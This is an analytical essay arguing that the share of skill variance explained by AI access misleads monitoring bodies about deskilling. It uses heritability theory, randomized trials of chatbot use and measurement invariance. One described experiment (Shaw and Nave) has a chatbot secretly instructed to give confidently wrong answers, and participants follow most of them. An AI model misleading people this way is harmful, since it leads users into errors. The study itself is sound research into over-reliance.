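Shenhar and colleagues themselves write that heritability is "not a fixed quantity like the gravitational constant". I think dynomight's objection to the title is right, and that it also applies to attempts to repair the AI metric. If a body adjusted its unexplained share for, say, unusually poor training in some firms, it would be publishing the figure for an imaginary workforce, and someone would have to choose which imaginary workforce to use.

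### When response curves cross

In *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006), the geneticist Richard Lewontin explained why no adjustment can turn a share of variance into a measure of how much a cause matters. He begins with two men building a wall. If both lay bricks, we can count how many each has laid. If one mixes the mortar while the other lays the bricks, it makes no sense to ask how much of the wall is due to each. Genes and environment also act together to produce a trait, so geneticists instead ask how much of the difference between individuals is associated with differences in their genes. That question can be answered, but Lewontin complained that people then treat the answer as showing how much of the trait is due to genes.

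He proposes instead to study response curves, which biologists call norms of reaction. A response curve shows how one genetic type turns out across a range of environments. When the curves of two types are not parallel, biologists say that genes and environment interact. *Why does the magnitude of genotype‐by‐environment interaction vary?* explains that one type may respond more strongly than the other, or their ranking may reverse from one environment to another.

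In a hypothetical example, plant variety A grows to 60 cm at 10°C and variety B to 40 cm. With each extra degree, A's height falls by 1 cm and B's rises by 1 cm, so both reach 50 cm at 20°C. In a valley where it is always 20°C, variety explains none of the variance in height. In a valley where it is always 10°C or always 30°C, variety explains all of it, but A is taller at 10°C and B is taller at 30°C. If half of each variety grows at 10°C and half at 30°C, the average height is 50 cm for each variety and at each temperature. Neither variety nor temperature then has an average effect, although each variety's height differs by 20 cm between the two temperatures.

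Crossing curves also mean that a variance share doesn't tell us how much variation would disappear if we removed a cause. If the plants grow in equal numbers at 15, 20 and 25°C, their heights lie between 45 and 55 cm, and the variance is 16.7. If they all grow at 10°C instead, temperature no longer differs between them, but the variance rises to 100.

Lewontin calls the analysis of variance "local" because its result depends on which types and environments a population contains. *Diversity and its causes*, a later account of his work, asks which mixture of environments the calculation should use: an even spread, the one that history produced, or one that suits the researcher's interests. A monitoring body faces the same question if it wants to compare a year when 20% of auditors had AI with a year when 80% did.

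Auditors may also respond to AI in different ways. In another invented example, half of a firm's auditors are careful and half are casual. Before AI arrives, everyone has to trace figures by hand, so the casual auditors get nearly as much practice as the careful ones. On an unaided test, the careful auditors find 15 errors and the casual ones find 13. After a few years with AI, the careful auditors still trace figures by hand and find 15 errors on the test, but the casual ones have stopped tracing and find 9.

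| | Average score | Variance | Explained by AI access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has AI | 14 | 1 | 0% |
| Half of each type has AI | 13 | 6 | 17% |
| Everybody has AI | 12 | 9 | 0% |

Once everybody has AI, carefulness accounts for all the variance in missed errors, even though AI widened the gap between the two types from 2 points to 6. A researcher who began studying the errors at that point would conclude that they are a matter of character, which is true in a sense but leaves out AI's effect. The simple formula for the explained share doesn't allow for the wider gap, because it assumes that people with AI differ among themselves as much as people without it.

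Carefulness is one of Rose's "markers of susceptibility". Rose also gave a real case of an exposure that reached everyone. Within Scotland, death rates from cardiovascular disease showed no relation to the softness of the tap water, because all Scottish tap water is soft. Researchers found a link only when they extended the study to the rest of the UK, where the water varies much more. The link may not be causal, but researchers could not have found it by comparing sick and healthy Scots.

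Marmot adds that the remedy researchers recommend depends on what they compare. If they compare children within a village that has dirty water, they may find that those whose families boil it are healthier, and advise everyone to boil it. If they compare that village with others, they may recommend a clean water supply. Likewise, comparing auditors within the firm would suggest hiring careful people, while comparing the firm with one that works differently might suggest changing how everyone uses AI.

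Taylor (2006), in *"The Analysis of Variance and the Analysis of Causes" Revisited*, objects that Lewontin's examples blur the difference between an effect and a measurable factor. Knowing that a crop does better in one location than in another doesn't show whether rain, soil or pests made the difference. Similarly, even a complete set of response curves for people with and without AI access would not identify whether the harm came from skipped practice, time pressure or the design of the tool.

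### Environments that follow ability

IQ had the widest gap between a small environmental share of variance and a large environmental effect. Turkheimer reports in *Missing Heritability Revisited* that the psychologist Arthur Jensen put the heritability of IQ at 0.8 after correcting for errors in the tests. That leaves 20% of the variance for the environment. Since IQ has an SD of 15 points, the environmental part has an SD of √0.2 × 15, or 6.7 points.

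But in 1987 James Flynn showed that in one nation after another, people were scoring 9 to 20 points higher than the generation before. (Whether the tests measured the same ability in both generations is a separate question.) At 6.7 points per SD, a 20-point gain would require the average environment to improve by 3 SDs. The typical person would need an upbringing as good as only about one in 700 people had a generation earlier. A synopsis on the blog Isegoria remarks that "What was known to be true was shown to be impossible" and gives a similar figure, the top tenth of one per cent.

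Dickens and Flynn (2001) resolved the paradox in *Heritability estimates versus large environmental effects* with a mathematical model in which people's environments come to match their IQs. A girl who reads slightly better than her classmates gets harder books and a place in a more demanding class, both of which raise her IQ further. Her identical twin starts with the same small advantage and tends to end up in a similar environment, even in another family. A twin study then counts the twins' whole advantage as genetic, including the part that came from the books and the class.

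In a simplified version, each point of IQ brings a person an environment that adds another half point. A genetic advantage of 1 point then grows to 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 points. If better schools give everyone 5 points, the same loop raises the gain to 10. Heritability can stay high throughout if people of the same generation differ little in the outside luck that starts the loop.

Other psychologists objected that IQ is too stable over a lifetime for the model to work, and that a closer match between IQ and environment should have widened the spread of scores. Dickens and Flynn replied that IQ is less stable than that and that the match has not become much closer. Their model proves that a heritability of 0.8 can't rule out IQ gains caused by better environments, though it does not prove that this is how the gains happened. Dickens told Scientific American that heritability is of little use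 for judging how strongly genes themselves act on IQ.

With AI, the loop could lower skill. An analyst who is slightly weak at spotting errors relies on AI a little more, gets less practice, becomes weaker and then relies on it even more. With the same half-point feedback, a deficit of 1 point grows to 2. The analysts' skill before AI would predict their current skill very well, so a researcher might conclude that AI had added little, even though half of the present deficit would have come through AI.

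### Customs change faster than genes

Response curves and feedback loops both depend on how people use a technology, which can change within a few years. *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, by Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna, uses skin cancer as an example. Genes affect skin colour, and dark skin protects against strong sunlight. The heritability of skin cancer should therefore be highest in a sunny country with many skin colours where everyone behaves alike and nobody uses sunscreen. When sunscreen and hats become common, pale people's risk falls towards that of others and heritability falls too, although nobody's genes have changed. Tanning salons would have the opposite effect, because they harm pale people most.

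Uchiyama and colleagues say that sunscreen masks a genetic difference and tanning salons unmask it. They know of no study that has tested these predictions for skin cancer. But the example shows that cultural change often has a direction, which Lewontin's curves leave implicit. People work to reduce skin cancer and hardly anyone works to increase it, so the researchers can predict which way heritability will move.

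Such a prediction is harder to make for AI. A rule that auditors must form their own view before opening the AI's report would give casual auditors some of the practice they now skip, which would mask the difference between them and careful auditors. A tool that filled in the conclusion automatically would reveal it. Firms want competent reviewers but also want reports quickly, and these aims push working habits in opposite directions. An explained share measured in 2026 would reflect working habits at that time, and there is little reason to expect it to hold even for the same firms after their software next changes.

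### What heritability is still good for

Researchers still use heritability, and some treat it as a measure of equal opportunity. If every child has access to equally good schools, family background should matter less and genetic differences should account for more of the variation that remains. Sokolowski and Ansari (2018), in *Understanding the effects of education through the lens of biology*, accept that higher heritability implies a more equal environment, but add that heritability would also be close to 100% if a country gave all its children the same poor education.

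The Carolina Abecedarian Project gave children from low-income families an intensive preschool programme. Years later, these children scored on average 5 to 7 points higher than an untreated control group on reading, mathematics and general knowledge. Scores varied about as much within one group as within the other, so a measure of spread would not show the programme's success.

Reading heritability as a measure of equality suggests what the unexplained share can, at most, fairly be said to show. In a workforce with plenty of people both with and without AI, a high unexplained share means that knowing who has access doesn't help much in predicting who is skilled. That may be useful to someone worried about a divide between the two groups, but it doesn't show whether they are equally good or equally bad.

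Turkheimer, a psychologist and long-standing critic of strong genetic claims, defends a different use. He thinks heritability estimates have shown that genes make some difference to almost all human behaviour, so nobody should simply assume that children who resemble their parents copied them. An estimate above zero is a reason to consider another explanation. He is much less interested in its exact size, partly because it depends on the method. Twin studies often gave figures of 0.6 or more, while recent methods that compare DNA within families give an average of around 0.3 across many traits, and he suspects that even this is too high. It is also impossible to tell from the figure how a genetic difference produces a difference in behaviour.

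Shenhar and colleagues want to estimate heritability because low estimates had made some researchers doubt that it was worth searching for genes that affect lifespan. A rough estimate is enough to address that doubt, and it is directly relevant because the search looks for differences between people. The same justification does not apply when a regulator asks whether a profession can still catch AI's mistakes, because that question is about the level of skill.

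### Where AI access differs from a family environment

In the comparison with heritability, AI access corresponds to the environment, and everything else corresponds to genes in a twin study. The arithmetic carries over because a variance share behaves the same way whatever the variables stand for. The example of the Spanish men is good evidence that an environment can greatly change an average while its share of the variance falls sharply, but it is not evidence that AI lowers anyone's skill.

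The methods used in heritability research also do not carry over easily to AI access. People do not choose their genes, and later events do not change the DNA differences they inherited, so if genes and schooling are correlated, schooling cannot have caused the genetic differences. People take up AI because they are curious, overworked or bad at the task, and employers give it to some teams before others, so skill can affect AI access as well as be affected by it. People have some influence over their family environments, as the matching model shows, but children do not choose their parents' income.

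A person's access to AI can also change during their life. Colodro-Conde and colleagues could sort their twins by year of birth, since a Spaniard born in 1955 went to school before the reform. They could also interview people over 40, whose schooling was almost certainly complete. But an auditor may start using AI at 45, rely on it heavily for three years and then move to a job that forbids it, so researchers can't use her year of birth to assign her to a "before" or "after" group.

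Most importantly, studies of AI exposure have no counterpart to the comparison between identical and fraternal twins. Biologists know how much more alike identical twins are genetically, so they can calculate A without measuring any genes. Researchers know of no comparable pairs of colleagues, with one kind sharing all of their exposure to AI and the other sharing half.

If researchers studied the skills of actual twins instead, the effect of AI would be classified differently depending on how people used it. If twins tended to start using AI together because their parents bought it, its effect would count as shared environment. If everyone used it in the same way, its effect would not show up in the variance. And if identical twins used it more alike than fraternal twins did, because temperament is partly genetic, some of the damage would be counted as heritability. The same error occurs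 in the simulations of omitted familial risk in lifespan, where the overlooked risk was counted as genetic rather than shared environment because identical twins shared all of it and fraternal twins half.

Suppose that the difference between the careful and casual auditors is entirely genetic, and that other, non-genetic differences add a variance of 3 to the scores. Before AI, carefulness contributes 1 of the 4 units of variance, so the heritability of error-finding is 25%. When everybody has AI, carefulness contributes 9 of 12 units, so the heritability is 75%. But the average auditor now finds 12 errors instead of 14, so it would be misleading to read the higher heritability as a sign that people's judgment has become far more their own.

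Comparing identical twins who differ in their use of AI would be more useful, because it would hold genes and much of their upbringing constant. It still wouldn't explain why one twin took up AI and the other did not.

In one respect, AI is much easier to study than genes or family background, because researchers can assign access to it at random, as Contractor and Reyes did with their students. Such an experiment breaks the link between access and prior skill without the need for twins, and it measures the size and direction of the effect in test points.

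## Using AI during a test and losing skill because of AI

Researchers can randomly assign AI while people practise a skill or while they take a test of it, and the two effects can go in opposite directions. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports both effects for nearly 1,000 high-school pupils in the mathematics trial that Fan describes. Pupils with access to a plain chatbot earned marks 48% higher on practice problems than pupils who had only their notes and textbook, but access to the chatbot lowered later exam scores by 17%.

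A statistician could calculate the share of variance that AI access explains in the practice marks or in the exam marks, and might call both results "the variance explained by AI". Only some pupils had AI while they earned their practice marks, so the share for those marks concerns access during the test. It measures how much AI helps, or how much people rely on it. Everyone took the exam without AI, so the share for the exam marks concerns earlier access, and might reflect deskilling or learning that never took place. A body looking for lost skill needs the share for earlier access.

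The size of the help doesn't predict the size of the loss either. The trial's other chatbot, which gave hints, raised practice marks by 127%, more than the first chatbot did, but left little or no deficit in the exam. Judging the two tools by their effect on practice marks would therefore make the safer one look like the greater threat.

Outside such trials, ordinary records don't separate the help people get from AI from the skill they lose by using it. Fan reports that the same students scored much higher on assignments, where they could use AI, than on supervised exams without it. But assignments and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes, so the gap doesn't measure how much AI helped the students or any skill they lost.

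### How much AI helps at the test

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) breaks down the help people get from AI. It analyses data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions from a pool of 396 in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each person answered three questions alone and then nine with a chatbot, either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

People working alone got 55.5% of the questions right, while GPT-4o alone got 71% and Llama alone got 39%. After adjusting for question difficulty, Riedl and Weidmann estimate that using GPT-4o raised people's accuracy by 24 percentage points and using Llama raised it by 16. People improved even on questions that the chatbot could not solve by itself, so they were doing more than copying its answers.

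To separate people's ability from the difficulty of the questions, the analysis uses the rule

chance of a correct answer = logistic(ability − difficulty)

The logistic function turns any number into a probability. It gives 50% when ability equals difficulty and more when ability exceeds difficulty. Each person has one ability for working alone and another for working with AI, and the boost from AI is the difference between them.

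This model accounts for 45.7% of the variance in right and wrong answers, and the rest looks like chance. Riedl and Weidmann call the explained part the reliable signal. The boost makes up 42.5% of that signal, or about 19% of all the variance. Both figures also depend on the ratio of questions answered with AI to questions answered without it, which was three to one in this study.

The 42.5% comes from comparing what people can do with AI and without it at about the same time. A loss of skill is a change in what they can do without AI, so the figure does not show how much judgment people have lost to it. The three solo questions came before any use of the chatbot, so they can't show an effect of using it. Some participants also answered each later question themselves before consulting the chatbot, but everybody was using AI by then, so there was no group without AI to compare them with.

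Even a rising share would not by itself show that people have lost skill. Suppose, as an invented example, that auditors find on average 12 of 20 planted errors when they work alone and 16 when they have AI, with an SD of 4 in both conditions. If half of the tests allow AI, access to it explains 20% of the variance in scores. The next year it explains 36%. Perhaps a better model has raised the average with AI to 18 and the auditors' own skill is unchanged. Or perhaps they still find 16 errors with AI but now find only 10 alone. In both cases the gap is 6 errors, or 1.5 SD. The share could also stay at 20% while skill falls. If the averages drop to 10 alone and 14 with AI, the gap is still 4 errors.

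Riedl and Weidmann's data also contain a figure that resembles the unexplained share. The correlation between people's ability when working alone and their ability with AI is 0.34, so the first explains 11.6% of the variance in the second and leaves 88.4% unexplained. Among participants who answered six questions alone instead of three, the correlation is 0.64 and the unexplained share is 59%, probably because a three-question test is too short to measure ability without a lot of noise. Some of the 88.4% also seems to reflect a separate skill. People whose messages showed a better grasp of what the chatbot knew got more correct answers with it, but not reliably more when they worked alone.

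A test that lets people use AI, as they do at work, would probably be poor at detecting lost skill. AI helped the weakest people most and shrank the variance in ability by 59%, partly because the strongest had little room to improve. Each extra unit of ability without AI corresponded to only 0.46 of an extra unit with AI. If that ratio also held when one person's skill fell over time, which nobody has tested here, more than half of the loss would not show up in a test with AI.

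### Following an AI that is wrong

Overseers matter most when the AI is wrong, and an average over all questions can hide what happens in those cases. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) controlled when the AI was wrong. They used seven puzzles that invite a quick but mistaken answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Most people think of 10 cents as the price of the ball, but it costs 5 cents.

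In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles, chosen at random, and the tempting wrong answer to the others. It explained every answer confidently. People consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

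People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with access to the chatbot solved 71.0% when it was right and 31.5% when it was wrong. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answers with minimal scrutiny. Access to the chatbot also raised people's average confidence from 65% to 77%, although about half of its answers were wrong.

A variance share for access would miss nearly all of this. Since the chatbot was right about half the time, people with access solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, only 5 or 6 points more than people without it. If the groups were the same size, access at test would explain about 0.3% of the variance in right and wrong answers, leaving 99.7% unexplained. That would not mean these people's judgment was almost entirely their own, because among those with access, whether the chatbot was right explains about 16%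 of the variance.

Riedl and Weidmann found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an older experiment in which 1,621 people could read an AI's advice but not talk to it. On every question the AI got wrong, people with the advice did worse than people without it. How much AI seems to help in such an experiment therefore depends on how often it errs on the questions the researchers choose.

Yet none of this is evidence of deskilling, because someone who accepts a wrong answer from a chatbot might have found the right one without it. Shaw and Nave's two later experiments allow a rough check, since everyone in them had the chatbot for all but one randomly placed puzzle. Among people with no time limit and no bonus, 46.9% solved that puzzle in one experiment and 42.4% in the other, close to the 45.8% for people who never had AI. So there is no obvious sign that a few minutes with the chatbot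 made people worse without it. But the comparison is loose, because the samples were different and some people got the puzzle before they had used the chatbot.

Effort strongly affects performance on such tests. In the third experiment, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned immediately whether they were right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% for the other participants. On the puzzle without AI, they were 64% accurate, compared with 42% for the others. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, but few people learn a new reasoning skill in seven puzzles, so most of the 22-point difference probably came from trying harder.

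### When researchers take the AI away

To find out whether AI use affects a person's own skill, researchers have to give some people AI, take it away and then test everybody. Liu, Christian and colleagues did this in three trials with a total of 1,222 participants (*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, 2026). The 0.42 SD loss that Fan reports comes from these trials, but that figure fits only two of them.

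In the first trial, 354 people worked on fraction problems. Some of them had access to GPT-5 in a sidebar for the first 12 problems. The chatbot already had each problem and its solution, so a user could type "answer?" and copy the result. It then disappeared without warning, and everyone worked on three more problems alone. People who had had access to the chatbot solved 57% of these, compared with 73% for the others, a gap of 0.42 SD. They also skipped more of them, 20% compared with 11%.

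This trial had a flaw, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but people who were bad at fractions could solve 3 with the chatbot's help. After all exclusions, the group with AI had shrunk only from 191 people to 185, while the group without AI had shrunk from 163 to 122 and had probably lost many of its weakest members.

The second trial fixed this by testing people before anyone used AI and basing the exclusions on that test. It was also much larger, with 585 people in the final sample. The gap shrank to 0.19 SD: people who had had access to AI solved 71% of the problems, against 77% for the others. The difference in skipping was small enough to be due to chance. In the third trial, which used reading comprehension questions and had 168 people in the final sample, the gap was again 0.42 SD. People who had had access to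 AI answered 76% of the questions correctly, against 89% for the others.

Skipping accounts for part of these gaps. If we count only the problems that people attempted, the success rates in the first trial are about 71% and 82%, so the gap falls from 16 points to 11. In the reading trial it falls from 13 points to 7. This correction is rough, since the people who skip problems may be the ones who would have got them wrong. Some of the remaining gap may also reflect effort, because participants received the same payment however well they did, and Shaw and Nave's participants responded strongly to a bonus with feedback.

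The second trial provides some evidence of a decline within individuals. Of the people with AI, 61% said they had used it mainly to get answers. On average, they solved 65% of the final problems, 10 percentage points less than on the initial test, while the success rate of people without AI barely changed. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. The groups had started with similar scores, but people chose how to use the chatbot, so those who asked for answers may simply have been less willing to work.

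*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), the programming trial that Anthropic summarised, tested a skill closer to oversight. In the trial, 52 programmers with at least a year's Python experience had up to 35 minutes for two tasks that required Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half had access to a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points (0.74 SD) lower and had not finished the tasks significantly faster.

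The researchers watched recordings of the participants' screens to find out why. The typical programmer without AI ran into three errors and had to fix them unaided, while the typical programmer with AI ran into one. That may explain why the gap was widest on the debugging questions. Four people who let the AI write all the code averaged 39% on the quiz, and four who repeatedly asked it to check or repair their code averaged 24%. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%, about the same as the programmers without AI. These groups are tiny, and again the participants had chosen how to use the AI.

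With 52 participants, the overall gap is also uncertain. A rough margin of error runs from 0.2 to 1.3 SD, which corresponds to an explained share of 1% to 30%. In an earlier pilot study with 20 people, Shen and Tamkin found a gap of 1.7 SD, which corresponds to an explained share of 42%.

In one of Shen and Tamkin's first pilots, 35% of the people assigned to work without AI used it anyway, a problem any monitoring body would face. In the next pilot, about 25% still did despite a warning, and some used it for the quiz as well. Shen and Tamkin then switched to another recruitment platform and checked the screen recordings.

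If people secretly use AI during an unaided test, their scores reflect both the AI's help and any skill they have lost. Suppose that half of a workforce has AI in its ordinary work and has lost 1 SD of skill. Having AI at work then explains 20% of the variance in test scores. If a quarter of this half cheats on the test and AI lifts each cheater's score by 1.5 SD, the average gap between the two halves falls to about 0.6 SD and the explained share falls to about 7%. Cheating raises the unexplained share from 80% to 93%.

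Bastani and colleagues tested their pupils in person. According to PsyPost, the trial took place in about fifty classrooms of a school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Four 90-minute sessions covered about 15% of the semester's mathematics. In each session, pupils first practised and then took an exam. The marks counted towards their grades, so loss of effort is less likely to explain the 17% deficit than to explain the gaps in Liu and colleagues' trials. The researchers write that the pupils who used the plain chatbot had leaned on it as a "crutch" and had probably learned less from the practice problems.

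### When the gains outlast the AI

Using AI and then losing access to it doesn't always leave people less skilled than they were before. Shen and Tamkin cite a study in which AI improved people's writing on tasks such as performance reviews and welcoming emails, but the improvement did not carry over to tasks they then did alone. In another study, consultants without a technical background could do data science with AI, which the researchers compared to an "exoskeleton", but not after they lost access to it. In such cases, whether people had AI during the test could explain much of the variance even though nobody had lost any skill.

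Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond found a lasting gain among customer support agents whose employer gave them an AI assistant that suggested replies during chats (*Generative AI at Work*, 2025). With the assistant, agents resolved 15% more issues on average. Software outages provided an unplanned test of how agents performed without it, and those who had been using the assistant kept their gains. They seem to have learned from its suggestions.

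Unlike the participants in the randomized trials, the agents in this study were doing their real jobs and had used the AI for much longer than 15 minutes. If using AI always wore skills away, the loss should have appeared during the outages. But the employer introduced the assistant in stages, not at random. Handling a customer's problem quickly is also a different skill from noticing that a fluent answer is wrong. An agent who has absorbed the assistant's standard replies will do well in an outage but may still fail to notice when one of those replies is mistaken.

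The agents also read each suggestion, decided whether to use it and saw how the customer reacted, whereas Liu and colleagues' participants could copy an answer without looking at the problem. This difference may explain the conflicting results better than any difference between schools and workplaces, and it matches the contrast between Bastani and colleagues' two chatbots.

### Small shares from serious losses

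For the trials that report a gap in SDs (d), earlier AI use would explain d² / (d² + 4) of the variance in scores if half of the people tested had used AI earlier.

| Trial | Answers missed without earlier AI | Answers missed after using AI | Gap | Explained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, first trial | 27% | 43% | 0.42 SD | 4.2% |
| Liu and colleagues, fractions, second trial | 23% | 29% | 0.19 SD | 0.9% |
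| Liu and colleagues, reading | 11% | 24% | 0.42 SD | 4.2% |
| Shen and Tamkin, programming quiz | 33% | 50% | 0.74 SD | 12.0% |

(Missed answers include skipped problems. For the quiz, the percentages are of marks, not answers.)

In the reading trial, people who had used AI missed more than twice as many answers as those who had not. If safety reviewers began to miss 24 faults in every hundred instead of 11, their employer would want to know at once. Yet if half of the reviewers had AI, the share of variance not explained by AI would be 95.8%, which looks like near-complete independence from AI. If 95% of them had AI, the share would be 99.2%.

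The effect on how many reviewers meet a minimum standard can be just as large. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and 5% of reviewers without AI score below the level a regulator considers safe. A loss of 0.42 SD would put 11% of reviewers with AI below that level, and a loss of 0.74 SD would put 18% below it.

The shares also exaggerate differences between trials. The gap in the first fractions trial is a little over twice the gap in the second, but its explained share is almost five times as large, because the formula squares the gap. A monitoring body that saw the explained share fall from 4.2% to 0.9% might conclude that most of the problem had gone away, although nearly half the loss would remain.

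Bastani and colleagues' summary gives the loss as a percentage of the marks, which can't be converted to a share of variance without knowing how widely the marks varied. If pupils without AI averaged 50 out of 100, a 17% loss would be 8.5 points. The explained share would then be 15% with an SD of 10 points, but less than 3% with an SD of 25 points.

### How long the losses last

To observe internalized deskilling, researchers would have to start with people who already have the skill, let them use AI long enough for the skill to fade, and then test them again after they had practised without AI. None of the three sets of randomized trials did this.

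Shen and Tamkin's programmers had never used Trio, so they had no knowledge of it to lose. They failed to learn something in an hour, which is never-skilling on a small scale. The finding matters for oversight because programmers constantly have to check code that uses unfamiliar libraries. But it can't show whether an expert who knows Trio well would forget it after a year of letting AI write the code. Shen and Tamkin also point out that skills form over months or years, and that their participants had less reason to learn the library than they would in a real job.

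The same limit applies to Bastani and colleagues' trial, in which pupils practised material from that semester's course. The trial covered several sessions, but each exam came straight after the practice. The pupils who had relied on the chatbot might have caught up after an evening with the textbook, or fallen further behind as later topics built on the ones they had missed.

In the trial with the surprise test, which Fan cites, such a gap remained after 45 days. That is too long for a passing drop in effort to explain. But it is still a gap in learning, and nobody gave the chatbot group extra practice to see how quickly they would close it.

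Liu and colleagues' trials come closest to deskilling in one respect, since most adults learned fractions and reading at school. But participants used AI for only 10 to 15 minutes, which is too short a time to forget how to add fractions. Those who copied answers had missed some practice and had perhaps got used to instant solutions, which would make working through a problem feel slower and more tiresome. Liu and colleagues suggest this explanation, and warn that the effects may build up over months or years of daily use and become difficult to reverse.

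That is possible, but the trials don't test it. The effect might equally level off after the first few sessions, or disappear whenever people have to work without AI for an hour. To find out, researchers would have to separate the effect of using AI during practice from the effect of suddenly losing it at the test, and then keep testing. Liu and colleagues gave participants only three problems after removing the chatbot, too few to show whether those who had relied on it would have been back to normal by the tenth.

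## Whether a test still measures the same skill

A monitoring body that tests auditors in 2026 and again in 2030 has to assume that finding 12 of 20 errors reflects the same ability both times. That assumption can fail if AI changes how auditors approach the test or which errors they have learned to expect. A change in the average score, or in the unexplained share of variance, may then reflect a change in what the test measures rather than in the auditors' ability.

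Psychologists state the assumption with a model of how skill produces a score on a single item, which for the auditors is one planted error:

item score = intercept + loading × skill + error

The intercept is the score that people of average skill can expect on the item. The loading is how much the expected score rises with each extra SD of skill. Error covers everything else that affects the answer, such as a lucky glance. Suppose that an item gives 1 point to an auditor who finds the planted error and 0 to one who doesn't, and that its intercept is 0.6 and its loading 0.2. Then 60% of average auditors find the error, and so do 80% of auditors who are 1 SD better than average. (For right-or-wrong items, researchers usually replace the straight line with a curve, such as the logistic one that Riedl and Weidmann used, and the intercept with a "threshold". The straight line is easier to follow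 and leads to the same conclusions here.)

### Four levels of invariance

Measurement invariance means that this model stays the same in every group and year researchers compare. Researchers test for it in four steps and, as *The latent structure of depressive symptoms* describes, stop at the first step that fails.

| Level | What has to be equal | What researchers can then compare |
|---|---|---|
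| Configural | Which items measure which skill | Only the general structure of the test |
| Metric | Loadings as well | Effects on the underlying skill, and how widely the skill varies |
| Scalar | Intercepts as well | Average skill |
| Strict | Error variances as well | Variances of test scores, and shares of those variances |

If even configural invariance fails, the test may be measuring different things in different groups, and comparing scores makes no sense, according to *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*. With metric invariance, one more unit of skill has the same meaning in every group. But according to *The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries*, the scale may not start from the same point in each group, so researchers can't yet compare averages. To do that, they also need equal intercepts.

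Shares of variance need the last level because of how the variance of an item's scores arises:

variance of item scores = loading² × variance of skill + error variance

If the loadings fall or the error variance grows, the test becomes less reliable, and the unexplained share rises although nobody's skill has changed.

The share has one advantage over the average, which is that it doesn't change when an item becomes easier by the same amount for everybody, because the variance stays the same. However, the share also depends on the gap between the average scores of people with and without AI, so the intercepts have to be equal in those two groups. An organization that tracks the share over time needs a test that works the same way for both groups every year, with the same loadings and error variances from one year to the next.

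### A loss that the total score hides

Suppose all 20 items on the auditors' test have an intercept of 0.6 and a loading of 0.2, so the average auditor finds 12 errors and an auditor with 1 SD more skill is expected to find 4 more. Between 2026 and 2030, every auditor loses 0.3 SD of skill. This lowers the chance of finding each error by 0.06 and should lower the average score by 1.2 points.

But six of the planted errors are references to documents that don't exist. By 2030 everyone checks references first, because they have heard so much about chatbots inventing sources. This raises the chance of finding each of the six errors by 0.20, which adds 1.2 points in total, just enough to keep the average the same.

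| | Chance of finding each error, 2026 | Chance of finding each error, 2030 | Average points, 2026 | Average points, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 ordinary errors | 60% | 54% | 8.4 | 7.56 |
| 6 invented references | 60% | 74% | 3.6 | 4.44 |
| Whole test | 60% | 60% | 12 | 12 |

The unexplained share doesn't change either, because everyone has lost the same amount of skill and the six items have become easier for everyone. If only the auditors with AI had lost skill and learned to check references, the two changes would cancel out within that group, leaving no gap between the groups and an unexplained share of 100%.

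The auditors' improvement on invented references is real and valuable to an employer, but they have become worse on everything else in the test. The improvement comes from knowing about one notorious kind of mistake, and the next AI system may make other kinds.

### How AI could change the items

An item can become easier because people know what to look for, but they may also start solving it by a different method. An auditor who has spent three years checking AI drafts may have stopped recalculating totals and started comparing the summary with the tables. On an unaided test, she would do better at finding contradictions between pages and worse at finding faulty arithmetic, even if she is about as good an auditor as before.

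Calculators provide a precedent. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, review how testing bodies dealt with them. When one study let people use calculators on a test of mathematical reasoning, the effect differed from item to item. The US National Assessment of Educational Progress now sorts its mathematics items by whether a calculator is irrelevant, optional or necessary. (Research through the 1980s found that using calculators alongside traditional teaching did not harm pupils' skills with pencil and paper, except in the fourth grade.)

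AI is harder to deal with because it can often do the whole task. Peh and colleagues consider a candidate who can't solve an item and submits the AI's answer instead. If the AI succeeds with probability c, and the candidate's own chance of solving the item is F, the chance of a correct answer is

P = c + (1 − c) × F

Peh and colleagues call c the item's "AI floor", because even a candidate with no skill succeeds that often. They intend the formula for tests that deliberately allow AI, but it also describes a supposedly unaided test that people take at home with a chatbot open.

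Suppose that all the auditors do this, and that the chatbot finds each planted error half the time. An average auditor's chance of finding an error rises from 0.6 to 0.8, so the average score rises from 12 to 16. An extra SD of skill now adds 0.1 to that chance instead of 0.2, so the loading halves. If AI access explains 20% of the variance in skill, as in the main example, the share of test-score variance it leaves unexplained rises from 84% to about 89%. The monitoring body could easily mistake the higher average and the higher unexplained share for good news about the workforce, even though its skill had not changed.

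A floor also makes each item less informative about the person, multiplying its information by 1 − c/P. For the average auditor this is 1 − 0.5/0.8, or 0.375, so the test would need nearly three times as many items to measure her equally well. The floor rises as models improve. Peh and colleagues recommend re-estimating it after every change of model, and in about 700 simulated runs they found that a current model could overcome many of the usual ways of making a task hard. With enough care, test designers can still keep the floor low. In trials of their grading, only one of 155 candidates who simply copied the AI's work reached the passing standard.

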